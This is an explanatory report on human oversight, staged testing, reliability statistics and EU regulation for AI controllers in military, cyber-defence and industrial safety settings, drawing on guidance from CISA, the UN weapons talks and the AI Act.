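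Another US document, targeting guidance from April 2026, says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The guidance also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

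The same question divided the government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted contract terms to keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, a promise to use AI lawfully would not have given Anthropic the limit it wanted on such weapons.

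### The UN talks

International negotiators have also had trouble agreeing on how much control a person must keep. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The December 2025 draft covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target criteria beforehand. An air defence system in automatic mode would fit that description. The draft would have states limit how these weapons operate, make sure people can switch them off in time, and prevent them from significantly changing their own mission settings through machine learning, but it would not ban them all.

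The expert group adopted its final report in September 2026. The report kept the principle that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with international law, but dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The dropped references matter to engineers as well as diplomats, because a commander can't set sensible limits on a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

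At the review conference that ended on 21 November, countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The expert group will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says.

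The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the position Russia had set out at a preparatory meeting. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form. It also argued that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons and that they could reduce harm. The Patriot inquiries show the weakness of leaving the form of control open, since a crew with the power to refuse a shot still needs time, training and a picture of the airspace to use that power well.

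### Isolating a computer

Cyber defenders face similar time limits but can take less drastic actions. (Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyberspace capabilities.) Security software can isolate a computer by cutting its network connections, usually leaving one open for the security team, or it can block traffic from a suspicious source. If an infection starts on one computer and the number affected doubles every 10 minutes, a person who responds after 40 minutes will find 16 affected computers. Software that isolates the first one within seconds could stop the spread.

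Isolation and blocking are well suited to advance authorisation because staff can reverse them, whereas no one can undo an interceptor's strike on the wrong aircraft. But reconnecting a computer does not undo what happened while it was offline. A nurse may have been unable to see a patient's test results, or a plant operator may have been unable to monitor a running process. The plant's trips therefore have to work without the network connection that the software may cut.

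With invented costs, the threshold formula shows why one rule for every computer is unsuitable:

| Computer | Cost of a false isolation | Cost of a missed attack | Isolate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | £50 | £10,000 | 0.5% |
| Hospital medication server | £20,000 | £100,000 | 17% |

If an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, the software should isolate the laptop but leave the server connected and call someone. A hospital would also need to consider harm to patients, which these sums of money represent only crudely.

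A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 shows what can happen when security software takes many computers out of service. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. The effect on staff was similar to that of a mass isolation, although the software had not mistaken the computers for infected ones. Technicians had to repair many computers by hand because they would no longer start normally, which illustrates that an action is reversible in practice only if the means of undoing it still works.

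In *Self-Healing by design* (2026), Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen of the Dutch research organisation TNO apply the same idea to ships. Their software periodically restarts programs from a clean copy, which removes some kinds of malicious code. Restarting a web server that has several identical copies does little harm, but restarting a navigation display could be dangerous. Their demonstration therefore switches to a backup display before restarting the main one, after a countdown that the operator can skip or postpone. The software also delays restarting the backup if the operator is already relying on it.

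Finner and colleagues also consider leaving a radar on during an emergency even when it is probably compromised, because a suspect radar may be better than none. This choice depends on the mission, so they allow for either a carefully developed rule or a human override. They report no measurements of how well the approach works.

### Act, ask or do nothing

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports measured results for a program that handles ordinary software faults rather than cyberattacks. The program can carry out a repair, pass the case to a person, wait for more evidence or choose to do nothing. It learns from records of past decisions because experimenting on a working system could cause an outage.

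For each proposed repair, the program estimates how many other services it would affect, how likely it is that staff could undo it, and how uncertain the prediction is. It rejects a repair that fails any of these checks. In an example from the paper, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects far more services and is much harder to undo. A program that considered only the chance of success would rate the two repairs as equally risky.

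Dai and colleagues tested the program by injecting 11 kinds of fault into a simulated train-booking system of 41 connected services. They compared the program with a runbook, a fixed list that gives one repair for each fault. A false repair is one that fails or makes matters worse.

| Method | False repairs | Faults resolved | Cases passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 18.3% | 76.1% | 0% |
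| Learned program, 20% limit on false repairs | 16.2% | 76.8% | 18.4% |
| Learned program, 10% limit | 11.2% | 78.6% | 36.5% |
| Learned program, 5% limit | 7.8% | 80.3% | 48.2% |

With the 10% limit, the program made 39% fewer false repairs than the runbook. However, it exceeded both of the stricter limits, so an operator can't treat the chosen limit as a guarantee. The share of faults resolved also includes those that people fixed after the program asked for help.

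Much of the improvement may come from people's help. The paper's formula counts false repairs as a share of all decisions, including those the program passed to a person. With the 10% limit, the program acted on at most 63.5% of cases, so at least 17.6% of its own repairs were false, compared with 18.3% for the runbook. It was still better than other learned methods at choosing which cases to pass on. When Dai and colleagues adjusted all the methods to ask for help in about 34% of cases, the program's false-repair rate was 11.4%, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others.

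The program also refers cases to staff less often when they are busy. It referred 27.8% of cases when staff were at half of their maximum workload, but only 2.8% when they were at 80%. This reduces interruptions during ordinary faults, but an attacker could deliberately keep staff busy so that the program made more decisions alone just when its evidence was least trustworthy. When staff are overloaded, a version for cyber defence should make only repairs that are easy to undo, and leave riskier ones until a person is free.

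## Testing and approving the system

Dai and colleagues tested their repair program on a simulated booking system, where a bad repair harmed nobody. Before a controller acts on a hazardous plant, engineers need to take it through several more stages that first expose it to more of the real plant and then give it more authority.

### From simulation to acting alone

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Evidence needed to move on |
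|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures in thousands of conditions, including dangerous ones | Errors in the simulator | The controller copes with its whole operating range in a simulator it did not train in |
| Hardware connected to a simulator | Late commands, wrong units, lost messages | How the real sensors and valves behave | The slowest response fits the time available, and the fallback takes over after every fault tried |
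| Shadow running | False alarms and strange commands on live data | How the plant would respond to those commands | Engineers can explain every large disagreement with the existing controller |
| Advice only | Whether people understand the proposals, and whether accepted ones work | The effect of rejected proposals, and anything too fast for a person | Accepted proposals had the predicted results, and people caught planted errors |
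| Supervised action | How the plant responds to the controller's own commands | Rare failures | A clean record that includes start-ups, shutdowns and disturbances |
| Action alone | Problems that supervisors had been correcting without reporting them | The rarest failures | Good results for as long as it stays in service |

In one stage of testing, the real control computer exchanges signals with a simulated plant. The next stage is shadow running, in which the system runs on live data and testers record its outputs without acting on them. CISA recommends a similar order, starting with quick, rough tests, then testing on realistic equipment outside production, and only then testing in the working plant.

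Engineers first have to write down the conditions in which the controller may run, because test results support safety claims only within those conditions. Hodge and colleagues also want testers from outside the development team to check the model on data it was not trained on.

Hardware tests often reveal problems that simulation missed. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris that had to meet 20 requirements, such as picking a good grasping point and avoiding collisions. Tests on a physical model revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements the system had appeared to meet in simulation.

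An AI that controls a slow process can go through all six stages. At the chemical plant in Japan, for example, operators entered the AI's values by hand before the AI controlled the valves. A plasma controller that acts every 0.1 milliseconds is too fast for people to follow its advice, so it has to go straight from shadow running to limited action. The EXL-50U team gave its network short windows within a run, and the DIII-D team used the ends of other scientists' shots. In both cases, limited exposure replaced the supervision that a person would provide in a slower process.

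### What shadow running misses

In shadow running, the existing controller keeps the process steady, so the new one never has to correct for the results of its own commands. Suppose a robot arm keeps a tool on a line by correcting its position 100 times a second. The existing controller removes half the error each time. The new one would overcorrect, moving the tool by 2.2 times the error.

While the existing controller controls the tool, the error stays at around 0.1 millimetres. To correct it, the existing controller moves the tool by 0.05 millimetres, while the new one would have moved it by 0.22, a difference that looks harmless. But once the new controller takes over, each correction overshoots and leaves an error 20% larger than the last. After 26 corrections, which take about a quarter of a second, the tool is more than 10 millimetres off the line. Engineers could have noticed the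 problem by calculating the ratio between the commands, since the new controller's were more than four times as large. They could also have tested the new controller in a simulator that responds to its commands.

Shadow running gives better evidence about a system that only trips, because it does not affect the process until it acts. Engineers can count false trips directly, but missed hazards show up only if hazards occur during the run. A month of shadow running has only an 8% chance of including a hazard that occurs once a year on average. Replaying recordings of past incidents can help engineers check for missed hazards.

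### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails in a share p of trials, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p at the 95% confidence level is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A system that completes 300 trials without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 1%.

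IEC 61508 groups protective functions into safety integrity levels (SILs) by how likely they are to fail when they have to act, which the standard calls a demand. The table shows how many demands a function would have to handle without a failure to demonstrate each level by testing alone.

| Level | Chance of failure must be below | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
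| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

A single failure during the SIL 3 test would raise the number of demands needed from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

For a controller that works continuously, the same rule applies to hours. Showing that it fails less than once in a million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one unit. A hundred units could collect those hours in under three and a half years, but the hours are only useful if the units encounter a realistic range of conditions. If all of them run the same network through one mild winter, the hours provide very little evidence about a hard frost, which might make every copy fail at once. Similarly, replaying one recorded fault 3,000 times tests only one case.

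Engineers rarely have to prove a fixed interlock this way, because they can use failure records from similar sensors and valves in thousands of other plants. They have no such records for a learned controller's neural network.

### Getting more from fewer trials

Simulation makes trials cheap, but a clean record in a simulator applies only to conditions that the simulator represents. If a share m of real demands involves something it leaves out, the bound becomes:

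real failure rate ≤ 3/n + m

If the system completes a million simulated trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.0003% of the situations the simulator covers. But if the simulator leaves out one in 200 of the situations the system will face in the real plant, the overall failure rate could still be 0.5%, and running more simulations would not reduce it. Engineers can only guess what share is missing until they compare the simulator with the plant.

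Fault injection means causing faults deliberately, such as freezing a sensor reading, delaying a message or jamming a valve. Engineers can use it to create events in an afternoon that a plant might otherwise see once in ten years. The space debris project team used it to show that its run-time monitors could detect faults. But it tests only the faults on the engineers' list, which may omit dangerous ones. If a plant has an average of one dangerous fault a year and the list covers 90% of them, a system that passes every test could still fail about once a decade.

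An independent safety layer reduces the number of trials far more. Suppose a plant wants harm to occur less than once in 10,000 years. Demonstrating this for the controller alone would take 30,000 clean years of operation. With a separate trip, the plant could divide the task:

- Thirty clean years, for example one year on each of 30 units, would show that the controller causes a dangerous deviation less than once in 10 years.
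- Three thousand clean tests would show that the trip fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

Multiplying the two bounds gives less than once in 10,000 years. Confidence in the result is at least 90% instead of 95%, because either bound could be wrong. The calculation assumes that the trip is independent of the controller, and that deviations the controller causes are no harder for the trip to handle than the tests were.

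### What to measure in service

Even a good test programme leaves rare failures undiscovered, so the plant has to keep measuring after approval.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case delay | The slowest response each day, from sensor to equipment | Any response longer than the design allows |
| False trips | Trips without a hazard per 1,000 running hours | A rise, or requests to loosen the trip point |
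| Missed hazards | Hazards that a separate trip or a person had to stop, or that records reveal later | Any at all |
| Operator overrides | The share of actions that people reversed, with their reasons | A sudden rise, or a fall to zero |
| Drift | The distance between live data and training data, and the error in the controller's predictions | Steady growth in either |
| Margin consumed | (highest reading − normal reading) / (trip point − normal reading) | A rising peak from month to month |

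An average delay can hide a serious problem. Suppose a controller must respond within 20 milliseconds and takes 6 on average, but one decision in 10,000 takes 30 milliseconds. At ten decisions a second, it misses its deadline about once every 17 minutes.

If operators stop overriding a system, it may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it. Testers can find out which by planting errors and seeing whether the operators catch them.

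Margin consumed gives the earliest warning because it changes before anything fails. In the reactor that normally runs at 160°C and trips at 169°C, a peak of 163°C uses a third of the margin. If the monthly peak rises to 167°C, the reactor has used 78% of the margin without tripping.

Drift can start outside the AI, and Hodge and colleagues list faulty sensors, loosened sensor mountings and unexpected weather among its causes. CISA recommends logging the controller's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines. It also suggests teaching staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

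These measurements are most useful if the plant decides beforehand what result will make it switch from the AI back to conventional control. For example, a plant that expects one demand on its trip a year might switch back after two demands in the same calendar month. If the rate stayed at one a year, this would happen by chance about once in 25 years. If the rate rose to one a month, it would happen after about four months on average. A plant that needs to react faster would have to use a measure that responds sooner, such as margin consumed.

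### When retraining reopens approval

A controller's clean record applies only to the version that produced it. Retraining can improve a network's average performance but make it worse in a particular condition, so engineers should compare the two versions case by case. The new version is not ready if it fails in three emergencies that the old one handled, even if it is 10% more accurate overall.

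CISA advises plants to keep refining their models with new data. That is sensible for a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, but it limits the safety evidence a plant can collect for a controller. If a plant retrains its controller every month, each version runs for at most about 730 hours on one unit. By the 3/n rule, a month without a dangerous failure shows only that such failures happen less than about once every ten days. Evidence from earlier versions may still be of some use if the new one behaves almost identically, but the plant can't assume that it does.

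Starting again from the first stage after every change would also be a mistake, because it would encourage plants to leave a controller in service after it had become inaccurate. A better approach is to agree in advance which changes need which tests:

- New data with the same inputs, outputs and limits: repeat the simulation and hardware tests, then run the new version in shadow beside the old one.
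- New operating conditions, sensors or outputs: repeat every stage.
- Wider action limits: treat the system as new, even if the network has not changed.

A system may need to be approved again when the plant changes, even if the system has not been retrained. For example, each controller for the DIII-D coils worked with only one wiring arrangement.

European law has a similar test. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the EU's AI Act, defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A developer that describes its retraining plan in the original assessment therefore has a better chance of avoiding a second assessment.

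### The December 2025 guidance

The CISA guidance is the most direct official advice on AI in industrial control. Three of its recommendations bear on approval:

1. Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.
2. Set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's output becomes too inaccurate.
3. Keep a fallback for every process that uses AI, either conventional automation or manual control.

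It also tells operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, and to plan for AI failures in their emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance is voluntary and gives no numbers for the thresholds, which would vary too much between plants for one figure to be useful.

For a task that no person can do, the guidance does not specify whether the person in the loop has to approve commands or can set limits and watch the process. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) asks for a person in the loop for "critical decisions". A fast controller could meet that standard if people decided when to start it, how far it could go and whether to restart it after a trip.

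The guidance also does not cover plants that have no workable fallback. A plasma controller can hand over to a PID formula, which several machines already have. But if a plant adopts AI because no conventional controller can do the job and people are too slow, it has neither of the suggested fallbacks. Such a plant should run only if an independent trip can bring it to a safe state, or if losing control would damage only equipment that its owner is prepared to lose.

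### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it, and bring it to a stop in a safe state. Article 26 requires companies using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

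Article 14 ties the amount of human oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it, and does not require a person to approve every action. It could reasonably be read to allow a fast controller whose supervisors set its limits and can end the run. The duty to provide a stop is harder to apply to a drone in flight, because the stop command would have to start a landing.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the new dates beside those of two other laws.

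| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that reach the market after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | Most of the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses that the AI Act lists, such as safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components in products such as pressure equipment, and equivalent rules for machinery |

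According to the introduction to the 2026 regulation, a system meant only to optimise performance has no safety function. But the definition of a safety component also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, so calling a system an optimiser does not necessarily exempt it. An optimiser that sets the chlorine dose in drinking water, for example, may still qualify as a safety component.

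The Act does not cover military systems or AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the research exemption probably excludes most of the plasma controllers. The Act also does not cover testing before a product reaches the market, except in real-world conditions, so it may apply to the later stages of a test programme.

Older systems get a further exemption. A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption avoids disrupting plants that already work, but it gives suppliers a reason to delay design changes, including ones that would make the system safer.

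Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in industrial robots and other machines, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Most of the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), and machines that reach the market before then follow the 2006 directive.

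From January, the makers of some learned safety components will no longer be able to certify their own work. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This plainly covers a component that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze. The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space, which amounts to a legal duty to set action limits.

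Several industry associations asked for the outside assessments to start at least 24 months after official guidance was final. The ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, opposed any delay. Companies have a fair complaint if they can't tell which products are covered, but during a delay, safety components that use machine learning could reach workplaces without an independent check. The July 2026 amendments did not include the delay.

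**Product liability.** The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not negligence. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the case excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Records of tests, delays and overrides are therefore useful to the manufacturer as well as to the plant.

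Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control. A plant that substantially changes a controller by retraining it without the manufacturer's involvement may count as the manufacturer. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so a worker hurt in an explosion could claim under it, but the plant could not recover the cost of its reactor.

### Standards for learned safety functions

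Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 assume that engineers can specify what a protective function should do and check that it does it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, considers how far this approach can extend to AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply the existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would make up the difference.
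- Class III: nobody has yet identified methods that would be enough.

The report uses a separate scale for how AI affects safety, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on one. A plant can use the two scales together. For example, it might let a Class III network tune a process for efficiency while a conventional automatic shutdown system protects that process, but it should not use the network as the shutdown system.

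TR 5469 is a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to include requirements, guidance and worked examples. Anyone relying on the series should check which parts have been published, since drafts can change. In December 2025 guidance, CISA warned that international AI standards mostly suited office computing, and that AI systems might not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require.
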